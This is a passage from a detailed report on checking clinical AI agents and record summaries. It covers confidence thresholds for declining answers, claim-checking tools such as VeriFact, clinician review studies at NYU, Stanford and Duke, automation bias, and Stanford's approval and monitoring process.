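| eICU, 70% of answers right | 253 | At most 109 | At least 638 |
| eICU, 90% of answers right | 22 | At most 2 | At least 975 |

On MIMIC-III, the 70% requirement removes 179 right answers and at least 189 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. Moving from 70% to 90% removes another 409 right answers and at most 190 wrong ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true for questions about drug allergies. But an agent that declines 96% of questions saves staff almost no work, and they would probably stop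 using it.

Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the measure uses the best threshold, chosen after the answers are known. A hospital has to set its threshold in advance using earlier questions, and the error rate on new ones may be higher. The 90% result on MIMIC-III is also based on only 19 correct answers. On the other hand, an answer had to match the reference exactly, so the researchers may have marked some acceptable answers as wrong. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one should answer more questions correctly to begin with.

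The researchers added the same confidence method to two other agents, which answered only about 40–50% of questions correctly. Neither could meet the 70% requirement at any threshold. A confidence score can only sort the answers an agent already produces, and these scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to make up for the low accuracy.

### What a hospital can change in a rented model

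Hospitals that rent a model usually can't alter its parameters, although some vendors offer fine-tuning as a service. They can often change its instructions, such as by telling it to write "the record does not say" and to list where it looked. They can also add a second look like Med-HEAL's, because it needs only extra prompts. If a summary feature is built into the record software, the hospital may not control even the instructions and may have to ask the vendor to change them.

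TrustEHRAgent ran on a vendor's model, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which vendors don't always provide. Song and colleagues found that asking the model to state a confidence score instead separated good answers from bad ones less well. A hospital that can't get the probabilities could have the model answer twice and decline if the answers differ, a safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested.

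Whichever method it uses, a hospital should include questions the chart can't answer when it sets the threshold, and count right, wrong and declined answers separately. It should set a new threshold when the vendor supplies a new model, because a score of 0.8 may no longer mean what it did.

A hospital that wants full control can run an open model itself. Google Research's *MedGemma* describes medical models that each run on a single graphics processor, and training adapters takes similar equipment. The hospital could then tune the model on its own examples and read its probabilities directly. But it would have to maintain the model, which would be much smaller than the leading commercial models and could easily lose more accuracy from its size than it gains from tuning.

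## Automatic detection of unsupported claims

A hospital that can't change its vendor's model can still use software to check the model's answers. The best-documented checker is VeriFact, developed at Stanford. It compares each claim in a text with the patient's record. Checkers like it agree with clinicians on most claims, but because most claims are true, more than half of their warnings can be false alarms.

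### How VeriFact works

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the text as atomic claims, so "She is allergic to penicillin and has a potassium of 3.5" becomes two claims. The model has already split the patient's notes in the same way, and the software stores each fact with the date and type of its note.

For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 relevant facts. A model judge compares them with the claim, gives a short reason and chooses one of three labels:

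- supported: the record fully backs the claim
- not supported: the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it
- not addressed: the record doesn't mention the matter

In one example, VeriFact checked 30 claims about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and marked 27 as supported. According to the summary, doctors had put him on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact marked this claim as "not supported". It gave the same label to a history of heart muscle disease because the retrieved facts didn't mention one, although "not addressed" seems to fit better. It marked the claim that he had been vomiting as "not addressed".

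Splitting a text into atomic claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, as showing no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. From this, VeriFact extracted the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection. However, in summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of whole sentences were too vague or incomplete to check, or were instructions or questions, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims.

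Medical advice is harder to split into separate claims than a patient's history. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing checkers that split answers this way are a poor match for free-form medical answers. For example, an answer may advise stopping a drug if kidney function falls. If the checker extracts only the claim "stop the drug", it loses the condition.

### Agreement with clinicians

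To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues took two accounts of the hospital stays of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The patient's doctor wrote one account of each stay and the model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other. They split both into atomic claims and, separately, into sentences. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each of the 13,290 statements, and the majority label was used. If all three disagreed, other physicians settled the label. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements.

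| Statements | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summary, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model's summary, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor's summary, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Doctor's summary, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives a slightly higher best result of 93.2%, from the version published in *NEJM AI*.

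Chung and colleagues conclude from the 92.7% and the 88.5% that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. The comparison also sets VeriFact against the clinicians' combined judgment, while it sets each clinician against another individual, who may be the one who is wrong. Suppose each clinician is right with probability p, there are only two labels, and errors are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability

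p² + (1−p)²

For this to equal 88.5%, p must be about 94%, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8% on the same atomic claims. For sentences, p is about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact. These are rough estimates because clinicians probably share some mistakes, and the VeriFact figures are the best from 72 configurations. VeriFact seems to be about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims.

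Clinicians agreed much less about errors. On statements that at least one of them had marked "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split among three clinicians gives 33% agreement, because only one of the three pairs agrees. This suggests that clinicians were rarely unanimous that a claim lacked support, so a checker's errors are hard to measure on these statements, where they matter most.

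VeriFact is least accurate on claims that are "not addressed", which it tends to label "not supported". The problem is most obvious in the doctors' summaries, because doctors knew things from the bedside and other wards that weren't in the available notes. For atomic claims in those summaries, merging the two negative labels raised agreement from 64.9% to 79.2%. A hospital that only wants to know which claims to check can merge them, but a doctor who adds something the patient has just told her should not be warned that she has contradicted the chart.

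The result also depends heavily on how many facts the search retrieves. VeriFact agreed with the final labels on 70.9% of atomic claims from the model's summaries when it retrieved five facts per claim, and on 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. VeriFact therefore flags some claims only because the search missed the right note.

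The order of the evidence can change a verdict. One claim was that taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone had caused a patient's confusion. According to the notes, he had taken Ambien, but an infection had caused the confusion. VeriFact correctly rejected the claim after sorting the facts by relevance, but accepted it after sorting the same facts by date and adding the times. Changing the order made little difference across the whole dataset, so a stable average can hide changes in the verdicts on individual claims.

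### The version for ChatEHR

Stanford simplified VeriFact to check ChatEHR's summaries. Shah and colleagues' software splits the summary and the record into 500-character pieces, each overlapping the next by 50 characters, instead of extracting atomic claims. For each piece of the summary, a vector search retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether they support all the clinically relevant facts in that piece of the summary. A second prompt classifies any problems as fabrications or contradictions.

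Cutting the record into overlapping pieces avoids both rewriting the whole record as facts and producing nonsensical claims like the one about the heart ultrasound. But a cut can fall mid-sentence. If one piece ends with "warfarin" and the next begins "which she stopped in March", the judge may be unable to identify the drug in the second piece. If an error falls inside an overlap, the software may count it twice. The prompt also has no separate field for a note's date, although putting events in the wrong order was one of ChatEHR's main errors.

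Shah and colleagues don't report how often clinicians agreed with this version. VeriFact's results don't apply here, because the judge, the search and the unit of text differ. The finding that contradictions outnumbered fabrications by about two to one is particularly uncertain, since it relies on a distinction similar to the one VeriFact handled worst. The team's manual review of errors from the pilot partly supports it.

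### What five summaries can show

Researchers evaluating Epic's IP Insights at seven hospitals compared their detector with physicians. According to Yesil Science, they developed the detector on 30 summaries containing 2,012 claims and validated it on five others containing 295. Using separate summaries was good practice because a detector usually does better on the examples used to develop it.

The detector and the physicians agreed on 286 of the 295 claims, or 96.95%. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 94% to 98%. But claims from one summary share a patient, a set of notes and often a source of confusion. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

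n / [1 + (m−1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of claims, m is the average number of claims per summary, and ρ measures how alike the claims in one summary are. With 59 claims per summary and a modest ρ of 0.05, the 295 claims provide about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the interval widens to 90–99%.

The more serious limitation is that overall agreement doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. Suppose the detector flagged 35 of these 295 claims, or about 12%, as it did in the other summaries. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, it caught every error, but a quarter of its warnings were wrong. If all nine were missed errors, every warning was right, but it missed a fifth of the errors.

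Five summaries are also too few to represent seven hospitals. If one in ten summaries concerns a transplant patient, a random sample of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none. The validation is good evidence that the detector broadly works, but only weak evidence of how well it handles difficult charts.

A better test would need many more errors. If a detector catches about 90% of errors, a hospital needs roughly 138 real errors to estimate that share to within five percentage points. If 4% of claims are false, finding that many errors means checking about 3,450 claims from 58 summaries, and more after adjusting for similar claims. At the labelling speed in the VeriFact study, checking 3,450 claims would take one reviewer about 140 hours.

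### Why so many warnings are false

Suppose each summary contains 60 claims and 4% of all claims are false. A detector catches 90% of false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true ones (its specificity). On average, a summary has 2.4 false claims and 57.6 true ones. The detector flags 0.90 × 2.4, or about 2.2, false claims and 0.05 × 57.6, or about 2.9, true ones. A doctor who checks the roughly five warnings will find about two real errors.

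This detector would agree with a perfect reviewer on 94.8% of claims. A program that never flagged anything would agree on 96%.

| Situation | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.2 | 2.9 | 43% |
| 12% of claims are false | 6.5 | 2.6 | 71% |
| 1% of claims are false | 0.5 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 45% |
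| Specificity rises to 99% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 79% |

As summaries improve, a larger share of the same detector's warnings are false, because there are fewer real errors to find. A hospital that installs a better model may therefore need a better detector too. The table also suggests that developers should work on specificity first. False warnings also occur in practice. In the small check of Duke's record assistant, only four of 17 flagged claims were real errors.

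A second check on the flagged claims can remove most false alarms. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 93% of the claims that both flag will be real errors, though the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 81%. The gain is smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes, which is likely when they use the same model or the same search.

### Checking without a source

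Some questions, such as those about medicine in general, have no patient record to check against. One alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers differ in meaning. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published an influential version of this in *Nature*, called semantic entropy. A language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The score is

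H = −Σ p(m) × ln p(m)

where p(m) is the probability of meaning m, and Σ means adding up over all the meanings. If the vendor doesn't supply probabilities, the share of answers with each meaning can stand in for them.

Suppose that, of ten answers about the pneumonia patient's potassium, five give 3.5, three give 3.8 and two give 4.0. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. If all ten mean 3.5, the entropy is 0, even if some read "3.5" and others "a potassium of 3.5 mmol/L". Simpler measures based only on wording would treat those as disagreements.

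Summaries need an extra step, because two good summaries can select different facts. The software can turn each claim into a question, ask it several times and score the answers. But asking ten questions about each of 60 claims takes 600 answers. Later in 2024, researchers from the same Oxford group trained small classifiers, called semantic entropy probes, to estimate the score from a model's internal activations during a single answer. This takes much less computation, but a hospital can do it only with a model whose activations it can access. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 compares repeated answers in a simpler way, declining to answer when two attempts disagree.

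Disagreement among answers is a useful warning, but none of these methods reliably catches an error that the model makes every time. If the software files last year's potassium under today's date, all ten answers may give the same wrong number, and the entropy will be 0. Consistent errors are common even without a misleading record. In Kalai and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Pro, the two-answer safeguard missed roughly a third of the wrong answers.

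### Model judges and their blind spots

VeriFact and Stanford's version both use one language model to judge another's work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. Among those that compared the judge with people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. So a hospital can't assume that a judge that works well on exam questions will also work on discharge summaries.

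*Artificial Authority* describes one of the stronger results, from Croxford and colleagues. They had OpenAI's o3-mini score summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. But a model can give a summary a sensible overall score while missing a wrong dose, so this is better evidence that models can rank tools than that they can find individual errors.

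Li and colleagues warn that judges can hallucinate and share weaknesses with the models they check. If both models misread a local abbreviation in the same way, the judge will mark the mistake as supported. In the VeriFact preprint, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them, so some shared errors could have passed as supported. The clinicians' labels would expose these errors in the study, but a hospital running the checker on new summaries would have no such labels.

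Judges may also favour long answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. When comparing two answers, they may prefer the one they read first. Researchers can reduce these biases by shuffling the answers, hiding which model wrote them and combining several judges. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of models can reliably match experts' judgments about whether a summary contains particular facts. Checking for particular facts can reveal omissions, which VeriFact cannot detect because it checks only what the text states.

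The measured error rate can also change when a vendor updates or retires the model used as the judge. If Stanford replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter judge, its count of unsupported claims would rise even if the summaries stayed the same. Stanford already reruns a clinician-checked test set when the model behind one of its fixed automations changes. Running a similar test when the judge changes would show how much of a change in the error rate came from the judge.

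### Before or after the answer appears

A hospital can check an answer before staff see it or audit a sample later. Stanford's published checks of ChatEHR were audits.

| | Check before display | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for staff | Probably several seconds or more | None |
| Cost | Covers every answer | Can cover a sample, such as Stanford's 10% |
| False alarms | Staff must check them, or may lose true statements | Analysts can correct for them |
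| What it can prevent | A false claim reaching the reader | The same kind of error recurring |

Delay could be the main obstacle to live checking. Most ChatEHR answers arrive within 20 seconds, so a judge that took 22 seconds would roughly double the wait. Checking claims in parallel or using a faster model would shorten it.

The cost of checking depends on the model and the volume. Stanford's method splits a 3,000-character summary into seven pieces, and the judge would read at most about 175,000 tokens to check them. An average ChatEHR session already processes about 800,000 tokens, so the extra cost looks affordable. Epic's 16 million summaries a month, at 60 claims each, would contain nearly a billion claims. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) consider leading models such as GPT-5 prohibitively expensive for checking claims against medical articles, and in *Med-V1* they propose small specialised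 models instead.

Only a live check can stop an error before anyone acts on it. Chung and colleagues suggest using VeriFact's scores to reject or revise a text before a clinician sees it. However, deleting every flagged claim in the 60-claim example would remove about three true statements for every two false ones, and one of those true statements might record a penicillin allergy. Marking doubtful claims and linking to the evidence would be safer, although staff may start to ignore the marks if most are wrong.

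False alarms do less damage in an audit, because analysts can correct the overall rate. If a detector flags a share f of claims, the estimated share that are really false is

(f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 60-claim example, the detector flags 8.4% of claims. The formula gives (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 4%, the true rate. But this works only if the hospital knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which again requires a large validation set. The correction also can't show which flagged claims are wrong.

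Published examples of hospitals that check every answer live are hard to find. Promotional text accompanying the paper by Asgari and colleagues says TORTUS, a company that sells software for drafting clinical notes, has built its safety monitoring into every deployment and provides "real-time safety assurance". The text doesn't establish that software checks each note before the doctor sees it, and the paper's own method relied on doctors reading the notes. Stanford was still developing automatic fact-checking and planned to add warnings for highly uncertain answers.

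Hospitals could begin live checking with claims that don't need a model judge. Ordinary software can compare a potassium value and its date with the laboratory database, or a stated allergy with the allergy list, almost instantly. It would catch a potassium of 5.0 when the laboratory reported 3.5, but it would miss a reaction that appears only in an old radiology note.

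## What clinicians catch and what they miss

Nearly every hospital that uses an AI agent relies on clinicians to catch its mistakes, but they miss some. In a simulation at NYU Langone, doctors edited AI drafts and other doctors' summaries, and reviewers judged the AI versions more prone to error even after editing. Checking every statement would help, but it can take longer than writing the summary by hand.

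### Three minutes to edit at NYU Langone

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors edit AI drafts of it. For 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each four to eight days long, they compared the hospital course written by the patient's own clinicians with a draft from Epic's tool, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

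Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the texts without knowing which came from the AI tool. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations" (hallucinations and other wrong entries). Eight senior hospital doctors, who also didn't know the source, then compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

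The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' versions. The senior doctors found the edited AI versions more complete than the doctors' versions and about equal in overall quality. On confabulations, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the doctors' version in 52 (only slightly in 43 of these) and preferred the AI version in 19. They didn't count errors, so we don't know how many remained.

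Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. But nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the AI versions may have started with more errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of 100 hospital stays in which unedited AI narratives were more likely to contain errors than doctors' narratives. The residents didn't know which texts were AI drafts, although they may have guessed. If they overlooked more errors in those drafts, the polished prose is a more likely reason than trust in AI.

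Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that the residents had never met these patients and had little time to spot subtle errors. In this respect, the test was also harder than ordinary practice. A doctor who had treated the pneumonia patient for a week would be more likely to question an invented gallbladder operation.

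The share of a draft that clinicians edit is a poor measure of its safety. Correcting a potassium of 5.0 to 3.5 changes two characters in a draft of about 2,000, or 0.1%. A resident could rewrite a third of the draft for style and still miss the wrong potassium value.

### Stanford's drafts in daily use

Stanford piloted MedAgentBrief, its tool for drafting discharge summaries, from August 1 to October 11, 2025. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the pilot took place on a 24-bed unit with 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialize in hospital care. Each night, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary, refined it using the patient's notes and checked it for hallucinations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* had reported that this sequence produced more factual summaries than a single prompt, at a higher cost. The software linked each statement to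 its source note and emailed the draft to the doctor, who could use, edit or ignore it.

The doctors used AI text in 219 of 384 discharge summaries, or 57%. They also gave feedback on the unedited text of 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Up to 22 of the drafts contained a hallucination under the broader definition, which also counts inaccuracies.

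The doctors saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, some potential for mild harm in 11, and likely moderate harm in one. (Stanford University's article gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110.) The draft rated for moderate harm said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so doctors who look closely at the same error can disagree about its danger.

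Many omissions had simple causes. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists events after the overnight draft, and laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A doctor on the ward would often know about these. In feedback on 147 summaries from the San Diego test of Epic's earlier tool, Kahl and colleagues also received more reports of omissions (46) than of hallucinations (5). Omissions are probably more common, as Asgari and colleagues found in mock consultations, but doctors who know a patient may also notice a missing diagnosis more easily than a plausible but wrong detail.

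The Stanford ratings therefore show only what doctors noticed. They also cover 88 of the 219 drafts the doctors used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so most of the rated drafts were ones the doctors liked enough to use.

The tool saved little measurable time. Of the seven doctors with earlier data, five spent less time on each discharge summary and two spent more. The largest saving was 2.9 minutes per summary, and the overall change could be due to chance. Yet TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that more than 65% of the doctors thought they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated that they had saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The researchers think revising a draft felt easier than starting from nothing. The logs may also have left out some of the time doctors spent reading notes or the emailed draft.

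Doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual cutoff for significant burnout. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because only ten doctors answered the survey, two of them got worse, and the pilot had no comparison group. The drafts also sometimes helped doctors notice clinical problems. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, described a draft that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which she said was important to pass on to the primary care team. Stanford kept the tool for another six months, then switched it off in April 2026 before introducing a similar one from its records vendor.

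### Comparing the two studies

| | NYU Langone | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation using past admissions | Daily work |
| Model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Who edited | Residents new to the patients | Doctors treating the patients |
| Editing time | Three minutes | No set limit |
| Who judged the errors | Senior doctors who didn't know the source | The doctors using the drafts |
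| What they judged | Edited texts | Unedited drafts |

Stanford's study is the better guide to how current drafts perform in practice because its model was much newer. The NYU tool had small context windows, so it had to summarize its own summaries, and the results often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't have this weakness.

The NYU study is the better test of human review because outside doctors examined what was left after editing. But neither study gives a catch rate, the share of a draft's errors that the doctor corrects before signing. Calculating it requires counting errors both before and after editing, but NYU's reviewers compared only the edited texts, and Stanford's doctors reported only errors they had noticed in the drafts.

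### Citations and checking at Duke

Duke's Scout attaches a citation to every claim and shows the relevant passage for claims from notes. Gao and colleagues tested it with 20 clinicians in seven specialties. Each completed ten set tasks, such as preparing a patient's history for a cancer meeting. They used Scout for five and the record alone for the other five, in random order. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which method the clinician had used.

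| | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Accuracy, out of 10 | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness, out of 10 | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance, out of 10 | 8.50 | 8.55 |

The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the gain in completeness is more convincing. The findings are good evidence that clinicians can work faster with a tool like this without producing worse results, at least on set tasks.

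The evidence that citations led to checking is much weaker. The researchers asked participants to verify their work and stop the clock once they were comfortable with it, so the 6.03 minutes includes any checking they chose to do. But Gao and colleagues don't report how often anyone opened a citation or corrected a claim.

The timing suggests that participants checked selectively. The five Scout outputs that the researchers reviewed by hand contained 187 claims, or about 37 each. If that is typical, participants who checked every claim within 6.03 minutes would have had under ten seconds for each, even if writing the request and waiting for the answer took no time. Accuracy may have held up because participants checked the right claims, or because Scout made few errors. A trial comparing Scout with and without citations would help separate these explanations.

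Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, but graders did not rate it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding facts in the chart yourself makes you more confident in them. If so, some of the participants' lower confidence was reasonable, because they knew less about where the answers came from.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to limited attention, since people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Simply telling doctors on a busy ward to be careful may therefore achieve little.

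Reliable tools can make people less watchful. Medical Economics (2026) describes a UC Davis Health pilot of software that drafts visit notes. In the pilot, 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors, but one of the flawed notes told a patient to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed. Clinicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without edits. Some of those notes may have needed none, so this doesn't prove that the clinicians failed to read them.

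At that error rate, about one note in 19 contains a serious error. If a better tool cut this to one in 200, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get one with a serious error every ten working days on average, and careful reading would rarely seem worthwhile. The better tool could still be safer. Even if the doctor caught only 40% of serious errors instead of 80%, the number entering the record would drop from about 11 per 1,000 notes to three.

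In another experiment, 20 participants answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which contained errors. Medical Economics reports that experienced physicians missed obvious problems, and that 75% of the participants believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggested that seeing many correct drafts had made participants less vigilant. Many clinicians in the seven-hospital study of Epic's summaries were similarly confident.

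*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. A citation is more useful than an explanation if the doctor opens it, because it leads to independent evidence.

### The cost of checking

Checking an AI draft can use up the time it saves. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that 122 physicians at UC San Diego with access to AI-drafted replies to patients spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

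Suppose the pneumonia patient's doctor needs 15 minutes to write her discharge summary, the low end of Liang's estimate for her own summaries. Reading and tidying an AI draft takes four minutes. The draft contains 60 claims, of which 2.4 are false on average, and checking one claim against its source takes 15 seconds. For simplicity, assume that the doctor finds errors only by checking sources, and that she never misses an error in a claim she checks. The detector in the table catches 90% of false claims, as in the earlier 60-claim example.

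| What the doctor checks | Total time | Time saved | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 2.4 |
| 12 claims at random | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.9 |
| About 5 claims flagged by the detector | 5¼ minutes | 9¾ minutes | 0.2 |
| All 60 claims | 19 minutes | None (4 minutes lost) | 0 |

Full checking saves time here only if each check takes less than 11 seconds. If links cut each check to five seconds, the doctor could verify all 60 claims and finish in nine minutes. Without links, she would do better to start with drugs, allergies and follow-up plans than to pick claims at random, because errors in those areas are more likely to cause harm.

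None of these checks would reveal an omission. If the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor will notice only if she remembers it or goes back to the record, which the draft was supposed to save her from doing.

### Interfaces that direct attention

Designers can make checking faster or show doctors where to look. After its study, NYU Langone worked with Epic to link each fact in a draft to the original note. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested an interface in which clicking a sentence opens the source note at the matching line. The 46 participants gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Participants chose which statements to inspect, and the researchers didn't measure whether they caught more errors. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes summary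 software.

The links can also mislead. The software classed a sentence as verified if its vector was similar enough to that of a sentence in the source note, so a claim could pass even if it contradicted the note. The software also showed only one source sentence, so a doctor who clicked on an old potassium result would see that it was real but not that a newer one existed.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, went further by marking likely errors. Their interface puts red flags on summary sentences that may lack support and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. A small model, GPT-5-mini, judges each sentence five times, and the software averages the results. It then sets the threshold for red flags using documents in which a stronger model has already labelled the errors. If k of n documents contain a hallucination that the flags miss, the threshold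 must satisfy

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the accepted risk. With 350 documents and an α of 15%, the flags may miss a hallucination in at most 51 documents. The guarantee is an average for similar documents, not a promise about a particular patient. On 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, the red flags caught 88% of the hallucinated sentences that the clinicians had identified.

The researchers also ran a small experiment with three clinicians and 75 reviews. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of omissions. With the flags, they found 60.3% themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. Coverage rose to 79.0% when including omissions that the interface surfaced. The reviews took no longer with the flags. This is one of the few direct measurements of what reviewers miss, but the three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, so busy doctors with no stake in the tool might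 do worse.

Red flags are quick to check. In summaries of hospital stays from the MIMIC database, the software red-flagged about two sentences per summary. Blue flags require far more reading. They marked an average of 71 source sentences, or 62% of the source text, so a doctor who read them all would nearly be rereading the notes. Flags could also make doctors trust unflagged sentences more, even though the 15% setting allows some summaries to contain an unflagged error.

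Larger trials are coming, but they may not show how many errors doctors miss. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day randomised trial with 284 outpatient physicians, which aims to reduce their mental workload. NYU Langone has also planned a randomised trial, and Small told Becker's Hospital Review that it would examine the quality of clinicians' notes and the time they spend on them.

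## How a health system approves and monitors its agents

Because clinicians miss some errors, a hospital also has to control which AI agents they can use and keep checking the ones it approves. Stanford has described its process in unusual detail. Stanford can retest a tool that does one fixed task whenever the underlying model changes, but a chat tool that accepts any question is much harder to monitor. Few users report errors, and even if a review of 719 summaries finds no serious error, the true rate could still be about one in 240.

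### From proposal to rollout at Stanford

Stanford Health Care set up its Responsible AI Lifecycle (RAIL) in 2023. Shah and colleagues describe it as a set of rules for proposing, assessing, approving and monitoring AI tools, overseen by executives from across Stanford Medicine.

At intake, the hospital decides whether a proposal is worth pursuing. Stanford's finance team estimates what each automation would save or earn. It estimated that a proposed tool for finding patients who could move to Stanford's community hospital would be worth $2.3 million to $3.2 million a year, almost entirely because it would free five beds a day. Other health systems skipped this step at first and regretted it. Muhammad Siddiqui, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start".

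Staff then classify the proposal by risk and carry out the assessments it needs. A tool that tells a prescriber about allergies needs more scrutiny than one that finds the parking policy. Stanford calls its main assessment FURM, for Fair, Useful and Reliable Models. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) describes it as an open-source framework for judging whether a tool is ethical, useful and realistic for a particular hospital. Some proposals also get an ethics assessment, in which staff ask the people affected about benefits, burdens, fairness and whether to notify patients.

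Local testing can be small. To choose ChatEHR's standing instructions, the team tested three versions with five questions about each of ten patients. A physician scored the 150 responses, and the team chose the version with the most points. This was a sensible way to pick a prompt, but 50 responses per version are too few to reveal rare errors.

Pilots can show that a tool isn't ready. In 2024 Stanford tested two automations with a few staff. Two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries drafted for nurses were. ChatEHR's pilot began in January 2025 with 15 users and grew to 150. Their feedback led the developers to add outside records and let users choose a time range.

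In August 2025 the team presented the pilot's results to Stanford's executive leaders, who approved a rollout to all physicians and advanced practice providers. Summaries in the July check had averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims, but the decision could still be reasonable if the tool helps clinicians find facts they would otherwise miss. Outsiders can judge such a decision more easily if the hospital sets an acceptable error rate before seeing the results.

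New users watch a training video that explains ChatEHR's features and tells them to verify its answers before relying on them. By the time Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, 1,075 people had completed the video and become routine users. Of the 114 who answered a survey, 99 felt prepared to use the tool. The survey measured confidence, and nobody tested whether users had become better at catching errors. The advice to verify was also hard to follow because ChatEHR's answers had no citations.

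### What Stanford monitors

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide Stanford's monitoring into three parts:

| Part | Question | Example from Stanford's automations |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Does the software run and receive the right data? | Staff track response times and error codes |
| Performance | Is the output right? | 81% of clinicians' feedback on the hospice screen was positive |
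| Impact | Does the tool do any good? | 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable got a hospice referral |

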